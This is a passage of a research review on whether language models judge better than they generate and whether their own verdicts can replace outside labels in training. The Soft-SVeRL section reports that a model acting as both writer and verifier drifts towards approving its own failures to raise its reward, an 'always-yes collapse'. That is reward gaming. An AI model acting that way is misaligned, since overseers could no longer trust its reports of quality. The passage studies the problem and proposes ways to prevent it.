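The results depend a good deal on the kind of task. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of knowledge, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small Sudoku puzzles, Song and colleagues found that the 72B Qwen-2 solved 8.8% unaided and about 26% after filtering its own answers, while the smaller versions gained essentially nothing. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) studied pragmatics, the use of language that suits its context. Many models were much better at judging whether a phrase was appropriate than at producing appropriate phrases, and skill at one was only weakly related to skill at the other.

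A low score may also reflect how researchers ask for a verdict more than the model's ability to judge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a test that places an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Fourteen open models reliably corrected the user's error but had an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for the same error in their own text, even though they had the knowledge to correct it. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly argues that the internal activity of small models can carry a good judgement that their written verdicts do not express.

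*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) removed several of these differences. Two models answered questions about a passage that contained everything they needed, then judged their own answers. On three of four benchmarks, they answered more accurately than they judged, so their verdicts were less accurate than accepting every answer would have been. The verdicts might still have helped with filtering, since a judge can catch many of the errors and still be less accurate overall because it rejects a small share of the right answers.

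Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. When judging, the models gave the passage only a fifth to a third as much attention as when answering, and they gave very little to the answer they were judging. If this is typical, better reading skills won't necessarily produce better verdicts, because the models hardly use those skills when they judge.

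Evidence is mixed on how closely generation and judgement are linked. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues compared the two skills across 11 models and 21 tasks and found only a weak correlation, mainly because the models' verdicts depended so much on which answer they were judging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that the two skills tended to fail together. Gemini 3 Flash compared two attempts to repair a text, only one of which had removed a planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed a hint. This may be because some errors are harder to notice, which would make them harder both to repair and to judge.

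These differences in task, measure and format explain most of the conflict. The studies broadly support the claim that stronger models judge more accurately, especially when they judge other models' work. They do not support the claim that stronger models benefit more from judging themselves. Practice at solving problems doesn't reliably improve judgement either, since two of Chen and colleagues' three models judged about as poorly afterwards as before, or worse. It is still unclear whether a model's ability to find its own errors can improve as fast as those errors become harder to see.

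### An experiment that could settle it

The closest existing test is *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which covers leading reasoning models. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. The models then judged written solutions, including some that had the right final answer but defective reasoning. The researchers made these by removing steps, shuffling them, or making the argument circular.

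The models' verdicts were at least 90.5% accurate when the answer and the reasoning were both right, and at least 97.4% accurate when both were wrong. When a right answer followed from bad reasoning, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 83.4% accurate. The models usually noticed circular arguments but did poorly with missing steps. A model could do well on the first two kinds of solution by solving the problem again and comparing final answers, but it would fail on the third, which requires following the argument. Newer models did better, which suggests that judgement is improving, but even models that solve nearly every problem are still worse at judging right answers reached by bad reasoning.

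The same study tested 195 people on both producing and evaluating reasoning. Testing West and colleagues' hypothesis requires a human baseline like this, which most later studies lack.

A decisive version would also vary the size of the model. Researchers would take several sizes from one family, trained in the same way, and give all of them the same problems in mathematics, factual recall and reading. Each model would answer every problem many times, which gives the accuracy of a single answer and of perfect selection. It would then judge two sets of answers:

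- **A fixed set.** All the models judge the same answers, half of them right, so the difficulty of the errors stays constant while the judge changes.
- **Its own answers.** The errors change with the model, as they do in practice, and the score is the share of the headroom that the model recovers.

Researchers would ask for each judgement in more than one format, with and without written reasoning, to tell whether a model judges badly because it lacks skill or because the question was badly chosen. Each human participant would have to both answer and judge the same problems as the models, so that researchers could compare each model with people who produce equally good answers.

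The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models judge the fixed set better but recover no more from their own answers. If so, a developer would do better to have a model from another family check the work than to wait for a larger model to check itself. Waiting for better models would be reasonable if both scores rose with size until they matched those people's, while models would need practice at judging if neither score rose.

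## Whether judging is easier to learn than producing

If judging is easier to learn than producing, a model that writes well but judges badly has missed some training, and a modest amount of practice at judging should fix the problem. The same practice will achieve much less if judging is as hard as producing, or harder. Many researchers assume that judging is easier, usually because of an argument from the theory of computation.

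### Checking a route and finding one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a tour that visits every town on a map once and returns to its start. On a map of ten towns and 17 roads, a program can check a proposed tour by confirming that each town appears once and looking up ten roads. To find a tour by trying every possibility, it may have to go through 181,440 of them. With 20 towns, the check takes 20 lookups, while the number of possible tours is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Faster searches exist, but nobody knows one that stays fast on every large map.

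The general question, known as P versus NP, is whether computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check (Fortnow, 2009, *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*). Most computer scientists expect that they cannot, but nobody has proved it, so Davidson and colleagues go too far when they call finding a solution "provably harder" for many problems. The gap between finding and checking has also turned out smaller than most experts thought. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and OpenAI's result both refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider notes that every proof of a problem's difficulty that assumed the hypothesis now has a false premise. But the refutation doesn't prove that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, so finding may still be far harder than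 checking.

An ordinary route between two towns is easy both to find and to check, but Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* that checking suits a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, better than finding does. A transformer can look up all the roads in a proposed route at once, so a fixed number of layers is enough to check it. Finding a route takes successive steps, because each town reached determines where the search can go next. If some widely held conjectures are true, a fixed number of layers can't do this on maps of every size. However, that limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for each word, so it can search step by step.

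Checking takes little work in these cases because the route contains everything the checker needs. But looking up ten roads can't verify a claim that a map has no tour, or that the model's tour is the shortest.

Whether judging is easier than producing also depends on how many right answers there are. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that if a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. Checking is then no harder than producing. With many right answers, a correct proposal may look nothing like the checker's own answer, while producing gets easier because any right answer will do. Sometimes both are easy, as when the task is to name an odd number.

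### Why the argument doesn't settle what a network learns

These results concern how much work a procedure must do if it always solves the problem. A network instead learns an imperfect procedure from limited examples, and language models are trained on far more finished text than verdicts on it. A model could therefore learn to produce text better than it learns to judge it, even if producing is harder, because it had more practice. For isolated facts, judging does come first, as Davidson and colleagues' models recognised new facts before they could recall them.

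*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) identifies another missing step in the usual argument that a simple rule takes fewer examples to learn because there are fewer candidate rules to eliminate. Developers often build the judge and the generator from the same network, so both have the same number of candidate rules. Judging is then easier to learn only if training favours simple rules over complicated ones. The paper cites considerable evidence that it does, along with several competing explanations of why.

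*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) proves that, in one set-up, a program can efficiently learn to tell members of a set from non-members, but no efficient program can learn to produce a fair sample of members. The proof assumes that certain digital signatures, which are easy to check, are hard to forge. In another set-up, a program can efficiently learn to produce members but can't efficiently learn to recognise them when an opponent chooses the examples. It can still learn to recognise them from random examples, so this is weaker evidence that judging can be harder to learn.

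### Learning a verifier first

Swamy and colleagues wanted to explain why a two-stage method of training models on people's preferences works better in practice than a direct one. The direct method takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The two-stage method uses the same pairs to train a reward model, then has the generator write new answers and trains it on the reward model's rankings. The advantage is puzzling because the second stage adds no new human judgements, and the team proves that under idealised conditions both methods lead to the same generator.

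Their explanation is that the reward model has a simpler task to learn. A model that judges paths through a maze only has to learn that good paths reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that walks the maze from any position must learn the right turn at every junction. Once training has found a simple verifier, reinforcement learning only has to search among generators that score highly with that verifier, a much smaller set than all possible generators.

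The experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise online posts. Both methods started from the same model, learned from the same preferences and used DPO. In the two-stage method, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than the other method's, whether the team used all the preference data or only part of it. A reward model much smaller than the generator chose among summaries almost as well as one the generator's size, which suggests that judging summaries was simpler than writing them.

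The team then made judging about as hard as writing. In one experiment, the summaries were only two words long. With so few choices to make, learning which summary is best is roughly as hard as learning to write it, and the two-stage method's advantage fell to about one point at most. Another experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A perfect judge would have to learn the reference summary for each post, and a generator that had learned it could copy it. The advantage disappeared in this experiment. Further direct training still raised the score slightly, so the generator had not reached its limit.

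Both results fit the hypothesis, but they may have a simpler explanation. A reward model that can't see the reference summaries will probably predict ROUGE-L badly, and training a generator on bad rankings won't help it, no matter how hard writing is. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for improvement by any method. The experiments show that the advantage depends on the task, but they don't prove that relative difficulty is the reason.

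### Ranking answers without producing them

DPO can also turn the generator itself into a judge. Its score for an answer *y* to a question *x* depends on how much training has raised that answer's probability:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *π* is the trained model, *π_ref* is the model before training, and *β* is a fixed positive number. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that such a judge can learn to recognise right answers without learning to produce them, even though a higher score means a higher probability.

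Suppose the judge scores every right answer at least *δ* higher than every wrong answer to the same question. The theorem states that a model can meet this standard even if, for every question,

$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

where *C(x)* is the set of right answers. The proof builds such a model by multiplying the starting probability of each right answer by *e*^(*δ*/*β*) and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the starting model gives a right answer once in a million tries, *β* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.02, the new model ranks every right answer above every wrong one but still produces a right answer only about seven times in a million.

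The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. The factor is the same for every question and can be enormous. With a margin *δ* of 0.2, it is about 485 million, and the model in the proof would answer correctly 99.8% of the time. Any judge of this kind with a margin this wide over every possible answer would have to generate well, because the margin raises the odds of a right answer by at least that factor. A model can judge well and generate poorly only when it ranks just some of the possible answers correctly, or when the factor is too small to make up for how rarely the starting model answers correctly.

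Razin and colleagues tested whether judging is easier to learn than producing, using Hamiltonian cycles on graphs of ten points. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs, each with one correct cycle and one wrong ordering of the points. On 200 new graphs, the model ranked the correct cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a conventional reward model. But when asked to write a cycle for each of the old and new graphs, the model never produced a correct one.

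The model tried each graph only once in each of three training runs, so a success rate of one in 5,000 could easily have gone unnoticed. The ranking may also have been easier than it seems. These graphs average 17 of the 45 possible connections, so a random ordering would include about four of the ten connections it needs. If the wrong orderings were random, a model could usually spot them by roughly counting how many of the needed connections were present. Orderings with only one missing connection would better test whether the model checks every connection.

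These results count against Swamy and colleagues' argument that DPO's built-in judge ranks answers less well than a separate reward model because learning it amounts to learning the generator. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to the built-in judge's reliance on exact wording. After training on one set of mathematics solutions, both kinds of judge ranked about 97% of new pairs from that set correctly. On another set with similar content but different wording, the separate reward model ranked 98.8% correctly and the built-in judge 51.5%. None of this contradicts the broader idea that judging is easier to learn than producing, which the graph experiment supports.

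Chen and colleagues found that practice at verdicts also improved problem solving. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows only that judging *can* improve alone. Chen and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict and may have judged answers by solving the problems again. The graph model, by contrast, gave a score without written reasoning, and checking a cycle does not require the search needed to find one. Chen and colleagues' models could also already solve many of the problems, so training could reinforce successful reasoning. Practice at judging should therefore help a generator most when checking an answer repeats the steps of producing it. Wu and Raghunathan's generator also improved with a verifier's feedback, but it was rewarded for correct final answers, so it was practising solving too.

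### Finding one false claim

Summaries are the clearest case for the view that judging is harder to learn than producing. A model can write a fluent summary in one pass and leave out anything it is unsure of, but a judge has to check the difficult claims too, and may have to compare every sentence with the source to find a single false one. If each sentence in a 20-sentence summary independently has a 98% chance of being accurate, about 67% of such summaries will contain no errors. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of accurate sentences would reject about a third of those error-free summaries.

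Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a related result for a learner that sees an endless list of true statements and no false ones. For example, suppose the "true" statements are all the even numbers and either all the odd numbers or only those up to some limit. A generator can avoid mistakes by producing only even numbers. A judge has to decide whether a model that produces every whole number ever makes a mistake, and it can't tell from correct examples because the largest odd number seen so far might be the limit. A single odd number labelled false would show that the model does make mistakes.

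In general, a learner can learn to generate from correct examples alone, but for most collections of possible truths it can't learn to detect false output from those examples. Adding labelled false examples always makes detection possible. These results assume that the learner has unlimited time and must decide whether a model's entire output is free of errors, which is a broader task than judging one summary.

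Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach the opposite conclusion about which skill is harder. They use a language model as a judge by accepting any statement whose probability is above a certain threshold, and prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \kappa$$

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and *err_judge* is its error rate when judging an even mix of true training statements and random false ones. *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and false statements, and *κ* measures a type of miscalibration that is usually small after initial training. If there are far more false statements than valid ones and the model misjudges 10% of the mix, at least about 20% of its output will be wrong. A model that rarely generates errors must therefore be good at telling true statements from random false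 ones.

The two proofs make different demands on the generator. Kalai and colleagues study models trained to match the full range of true statements, while Karbasi and colleagues allow a generator to keep to safe ones. The kind of error also matters, because random false statements are more like the easy wrong summaries that GPT-4 always avoided in West and colleagues' test than the hard ones that usually fooled it.

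Evidence from longer texts is thin. The summaries in that GPT-4 test were only about a sentence long, so the difficulty came from the false details rather than the amount of text to check. Karbasi and colleagues cite studies in which language models were much worse than people at detecting false statements, and others in which fine-tuning on labelled errors helped, which suggests that lack of training is at least part of the problem. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, even small reward models were good at choosing summaries, but a judge can often use style and coverage to predict which summary a reader will prefer, without finding a false claim.

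*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on difficult mathematics, three leading models judged the steps of their own solutions with an accuracy higher than the share of those steps that were correct. A judge that accepted every step would have had an accuracy equal to that share, so the models did more than accept everything. But on problems where most steps were wrong, a judge that rejected every step would also have exceeded that share.

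For creative work, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that judging has an even larger advantage, because a writer must search for something both good and new. A judge doesn't have to search for the story, but it needs to know a lot of existing work to tell whether the story is new. The paper also accepts that an approximate judge can raise average quality without guaranteeing that any particular answer is good.

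### Which remedies follow

If judging is easier to learn, developers should train models to give verdicts or build small separate verifiers, then use the verdicts to select answers or train the generator. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) takes this idea furthest. Its networks learn to score how well a prediction fits the input, then generate by adjusting the prediction to improve its score. But even when judging is easy, best-of-N will usually fail if the generator almost never produces a right answer, as with the graphs, because there will be no right answer to select.

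Where judging is harder, changing the judge's task makes more sense than adding practice on whole answers. A system could split a summary into claims and require the generator to cite a passage for each, so that the judge only has to compare each claim with a short passage and check that the passage is not misleading out of context. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem also suggests spending money on labelled false claims, since more examples of good summaries may not teach a judge to find errors.

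Comparing accuracy scores won't show which skill is easier to learn, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a correct tour. A fairer test would train one copy of a model to write accurate summaries and another to judge them, using the same labelled examples and the same total computation. The trained judge would choose among several summaries from the original model, and people would count the false claims in its choices and in the trained writer's summaries. If the judge's choices contained fewer false claims even in long summaries, training a judge would be the better remedy. If its advantage disappeared as the summaries grew longer, developers would do better to have it check one claim at a time.

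## Whether a model's own verdicts can replace outside labels

The remedies that worked best relied on labels from outside the model, and even DeepSeek's automatic labels began with expert scores. Outside labels are expensive, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that they become harder to get as models approach or pass human experts. Consistency fine-tuning tried to do without them by training on answers the model itself approved. Newer methods try the same in reinforcement learning, where the model produces new labels as it trains, so an early mistake can affect all later labels.

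### Treating the majority answer as correct

The simplest method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), has the model answer each question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. The reward for a response *y* to a question *x* is

$$r(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{ans}(y) = \text{maj}(Y)\,]$$

where *ans(y)* is the response's final answer and *maj(Y)* is the most common answer among all the sampled responses *Y*. Training then continues as if this were the known solution.

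Suppose a model is asked ten times for the overall change in a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. Seven responses say the price is unchanged, two say it is 2% lower, and one correctly says it is 4% lower. If the majority answer serves as the label, the seven "unchanged" responses each earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. Under GRPO, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each "unchanged" response gets an advantage of about 0.65 and the correct one gets −1.53. With a true label, the correct response would have got an advantage of 3. Training on the majority label instead makes the error more common, and the next vote will probably be more lopsided.

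He and colleagues work out how fast this can happen. If each round of training ran until it had nothing left to gain, the majority answer's share *p* would become

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

where *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. With *β* = 1, three rounds would take "unchanged" from 70% of responses to 86%, 95% and 98%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. If the seven responses had been right, the same process would have helped.

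A wrong label does less harm when the model's errors are scattered. If three of ten responses wrongly said "unchanged", one was right and the other six gave six different wrong answers, the most common answer would still be the wrong label, but those six would correctly earn no reward. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, saw this effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote. Only about 70% of the labels were right, but about 95% of the rewards were right at the start. The share of correct rewards fell to about 80% as training made the model's answers more alike, a problem they call the "consensus trap".

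### Early gains and later collapse

In He and colleagues' experiments, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on true labels. Later, accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. Changing the settings only delayed the fall, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the training problems. The 2026 study *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also reports failures in long training, except in a model specialised in mathematics, which stayed stable with majority voting.

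Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some of a network's parameters mainly affect one problem, while others push every answer in the same direction, for instance towards a particular number. With more problems, each one comes up less often, so its answer takes longer to settle. Meanwhile, every problem strengthens the push in the shared direction, which has more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to everything. Ding prevented collapse in a small network by removing the shared direction, and brought it back by restoring that direction.

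Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why voting works so well early on. Each update combines the effects of many problems. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, while the right labels reinforce each other. The researchers tested this by corrupting true labels and scoring how closely the direction of the resulting update matched the original, where 1 means identical. Flipping up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping 20% by a shared rule that favoured short responses reduced the score to 0.29. Majority voting scored 0.997. By this account, the error about the price would do little harm if isolated, but much more if the model made it on every percentage problem.

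Voting still fell behind true labels in Wilson and colleagues' own training runs. Before training, the majority answer among 64 from Qwen3-4B-Base was right on 74.7% of MATH500 problems. After 20 steps, the figure was 77.2% with voting and 84.5% with true labels. They cannot fully explain the difference, but they found that the errors from successive steps had a slight common direction. That fits Ding's account, in which a small shared tendency takes time to grow.

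### Filtering shared errors with CoVerRL

CoVerRL adds a check on the majority answer. One model acts as both generator and verifier, and for each problem the system works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 responses, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label.
2. The model judges up to eight of the responses that gave this answer. Unless more than half of the verdicts are favourable, the system drops the problem.
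3. If the problem stays, the system gives the verifier equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" cases. Responses with the majority answer count as right, and a response with the least common answer counts as wrong.
4. Whenever the model judges a response to be wrong, it writes revised versions and earns a reward for reaching the majority answer.
5. One update trains the model on answering, judging and revising together.

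In the price example, the verifier would have to approve at least four of the seven "unchanged" responses to keep the problem. If it approved fewer, the model would learn nothing from the problem, including the error. If it approved enough, the rarest answer, "4% lower", would become the example of a wrong one, and training would teach the verifier to reject the only correct response. The method therefore needs the majority to be right on most problems, so that the verifier can learn to recognize sound reasoning and apply this to the rest.

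Pan, Yan and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, their first answers were 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than with TTRL. When the models could check and revise their answers, the advantage was 4.7 to 5.9 points. In the smallest model, the verifier went from filtering out about 22% of wrong labels to nearly 50%, while it dropped about 5% of right ones. Filtering at those final rates would raise the share of right labels from 70% to 82%. The actual share reached 88%, so the generator's answers had probably improved too.

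The three models' verdicts on MATH500 were 54% to 57% accurate before training and 77% to 87% accurate afterwards. On AIME 2024 and GPQA, however, all three would have scored higher by rejecting every answer. Models trained with known answers also had this weakness on hard benchmarks.

The team then removed parts of the method from the smallest model's training. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

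| Version | First answer | After checking and revising |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting alone (TTRL) | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Full CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| No filtering of labels | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Verifier not trained | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| No practice at revising | 35.0% | 34.2% |

Without verifier training, almost all of the advantage over TTRL disappeared. Without the filter, about two thirds of the advantage after revision remained, so practice at judging and revising helped even when the shared errors stayed in the training data.

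Balancing the cases also seems to matter. In a test that combined majority voting with an existing method that did not balance them, the verifier came to reject nearly everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. That method also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

### Checking only when the vote is weak

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that a model's verdicts improved on majority voting mainly when the vote was split. The advantage peaked at more than five points when few responses agreed and was close to zero otherwise. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, therefore treats each problem according to the majority answer's share of 64 responses:

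- **60% or more.** The majority answer becomes the label and also serves to train the verifier. Responses that match it earn a small bonus if they are unusually long or short, which encourages varied solutions.
- **40% to 60%.** The majority answer becomes the label, with no verification.
- **Below 40%.** The model checks each of the five most common answers eight times by putting it back into the problem. The label is the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks. If none passes, the system skips the problem.

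This would not help with the price example. Seven responses out of ten is a 70% majority, so the system would accept "unchanged" and train the verifier to approve it. CoVerRL might catch such an error, but TTRL-CoCoV is more likely to find a right answer when the vote is split.

The researchers trained two models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. Unlike Pan, Yan and colleagues, they included a comparison with true labels. "Any of 16" is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was right.

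| Training | 4B: one answer | 4B: any of 16 | 8B: one answer | 8B: any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| Majority voting | 32.7% | 51.3% | 38.2% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-CoCoV | 42.5% | 70.0% | 44.4% | 72.5% |
| True labels | 45.6% | 70.2% | 50.6% | 74.2% |

Training with majority voting made the models' single answers more accurate, but the models solved fewer problems in 16 tries than before training. TTRL-CoCoV avoided that loss, and its gains in single-answer accuracy were 78% and 68% of those from training with true labels. The paper also reports that TTRL-CoCoV beat true-label training by 2.5 points on three benchmarks, but only after an extra phase of training that the true-label model did not receive.

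Freezing the verifier at its starting level cut single-answer accuracy on AIME 2025 from 18.2% to 9.8%, and success within 16 tries from 47.0% to 28.8%. As the generator kept changing, the frozen verifier's error rate on the generator's answers rose above 35%. CoVerRL also depended on a verifier that keeps learning.

Much of the improvement came from the bonus for unusual lengths. Single-answer accuracy on AIME 2025 was 13.5% without the bonus and 8.5% with neither the bonus nor the verifier. On AMC and GPQA, the version with neither did slightly better on single answers than the version with only the verifier.

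### Why a shared model drifts towards approval

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model turns each instruction into a checklist, and the verifier judges each item separately. The reward gives partial credit based on how many items the response satisfies.

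When a model uses the same parameters to write and to judge, it can raise its reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently. Suppose 60% of its responses meet a requirement, and it approves 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Its average reward is 0.66. Meeting the requirement 70% of the time would raise this to 0.72, but approving 60% of the failures instead of 30% would raise it to 0.78 without improving the writing. A model also tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response it produces most easily, so its initial verdicts are least reliable on the responses it will judge most often during training.

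The researchers trained Command R7B, a model from the AI company Cohere, in this way. Its score on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, a failure they call "always-yes collapse". Pan, Yan and colleagues' unbalanced verifier drifted towards rejecting everything instead, because it learned from fixed labels and got no reward for approving its own work.

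Soft-SVeRL adds two terms to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

The first term rewards responses that satisfy the checklist. The second rewards correct verdicts on examples with known labels. It can also include the model's own recent responses when repeated verdicts on them mostly agree. The third penalizes saying "yes" to items in responses that failed the checklist as a whole. The weights *λ* set the strength of the last two terms.

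With labelled examples, three verdicts per item and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model reached 74.8% on IFEval after 100 steps. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raised the score to 75.6%, possibly because the penalty also discourages some correct verdicts. For example, if a response has three bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty also discourages the correct "yes" to the first two requirements. Adding the model's own recent responses brought the score to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts per item brought it to 77.0%.

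The total gain was 3.1 points. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as a separate verifier, the same starting model reached 82.4% after 200 steps. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled examples, and they did not test the two terms without such examples. The stabilised runs stopped at 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would keep working for the 400 steps over which the original method failed.

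He and colleagues had more success with Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that judged its own expressions improved from above 60% to above 80%. Judging is much easier here because the model only has to calculate the expression's value and compare it with the target. Self-training can therefore work when verdicts are easy to reach, though for Countdown a short program could also provide them.

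### Logic puzzles without an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* tests how close a model can get to the results of training on true labels when it has only questions and its own judgement. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she must be a knave, because a knight could not say it. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob is a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

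Three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. In the basic method, the model judges each answer several times, answers with split verdicts are discarded, and DPO trains the model to prefer approved answers over rejected ones. In the second method, the model also criticises and revises its answers, and is trained on cases where a revision turns a rejected answer into an approved one. The basic method's figures are the best of four settings.

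| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own criticism and revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Self-training barely helped the 1B model, although true labels did help it. With revision, self-training gave the 4B model about 72% of the gain from true labels and the 12B model about 87%. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 12B model scored 27.5% with revision and 27.0% with true labels, too close to tell which works better. The true-label runs used the basic method without revision, so they might have done better with it.

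More rounds did not close the gap for the 4B model. Its best result from its own verdicts was 44.8%, after training on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. True labels in both stages gave 53.3%, as did self-training in the first stage followed by true labels in the second. True labels first and self-training second gave at most 48.0%. In this experiment, the model needed true labels only on the harder puzzles to match the result from using them throughout.

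Self-training also did little to change the share of puzzles the model could solve at least once in 32 tries. It mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. When the 4B model trained instead on varied mathematics and science prompts, many of which had no answer that a program could check, it gained only 1.6 points on MATH500.

### How much outside truth is needed

Self-training works best where the model is already right more often than wrong, or where its answers are easy to check. In both cases, it makes the model's existing abilities more reliable. CoVerRL and TTRL-CoCoV improve on plain voting, but *TRUER* (2026) points out that their verifiers still learn from the model's consensus. An error that the model makes confidently and also judges correct will go uncaught, as it did with consistency training.

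A limited number of true labels may be enough to correct such errors. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that true labels for selected problems, mostly ones where the majority vote was wrong, substantially reduced collapse. Choosing the ideal problems to label requires knowing which votes are wrong, so a developer would have to guess. The results on logic puzzles suggest starting with the hardest problems. *TRUER* proposes learning from labels on one task how to correct rewards, then applying the frozen corrector to another task without labels. That would save money, but the corrector might fall behind the generator, as the frozen verifiers did.

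The existing runs are too short to show whether self-training can work without any true labels. Pan, Yan and colleagues trained for two passes through their problems, and Li, Shan and colleagues trained for one. He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after about four passes. Developers also need some problems with known answers to tell when accuracy has started to fall, because the model's own reward keeps rising.

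A decisive test would train models without labels for several thousand steps on easy problems and score them on much harder ones. The logic puzzles would suit this test, with models training on puzzles about up to four people and being tested on puzzles about eight or more. Different copies of the same model would learn from majority votes, from a verifier that trains alongside the generator, from true labels on 1% of the problems, or from true labels on all of them. The researchers would fix the stopping point in advance so that nobody could use the true answers to choose it.

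The experiment would measure each copy's accuracy on single answers, its success over many tries, and its verdicts on a fixed set of solutions to the harder puzzles. If the copy with a verifier matched full true-label training on all three measures, a model's own verdicts could replace outside labels, at least for puzzles of this kind. If its single answers improved but it solved no new puzzles over many tries, self-training would be a way to make better use of existing ability. If the copy with 1% of the labels matched full training and the label-free copies did not, developers should spend their money on labels for a few well-chosen answers.

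## Image models that recognise errors they cannot avoid making

Midjourney could draw pictures but not read them, so the 2023 tests had to use other models as judges. Unified multimodal models accept text and pictures as input and can produce either, so researchers can have a model draw a scene and then question it about the result. Some of these models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, while others pair a language model with a separate component that draws. BAGEL, an open model that most of the experiments below use, has one set of parameters for reading pictures and writing text and another for drawing.

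These models are usually better at judging pictures than at drawing them. A model may detect that a picture has six frogs when the request was for seven, yet fail to draw seven itself. This generation-verification gap is the opposite of the fault in the story about the house, so researchers try the opposite remedy and use the model's judgement to improve what it generates. However, much of the evidence concerns pictures that someone else supplied, and a model that judges those well can still misjudge its own.

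### The same question in words and in pictures

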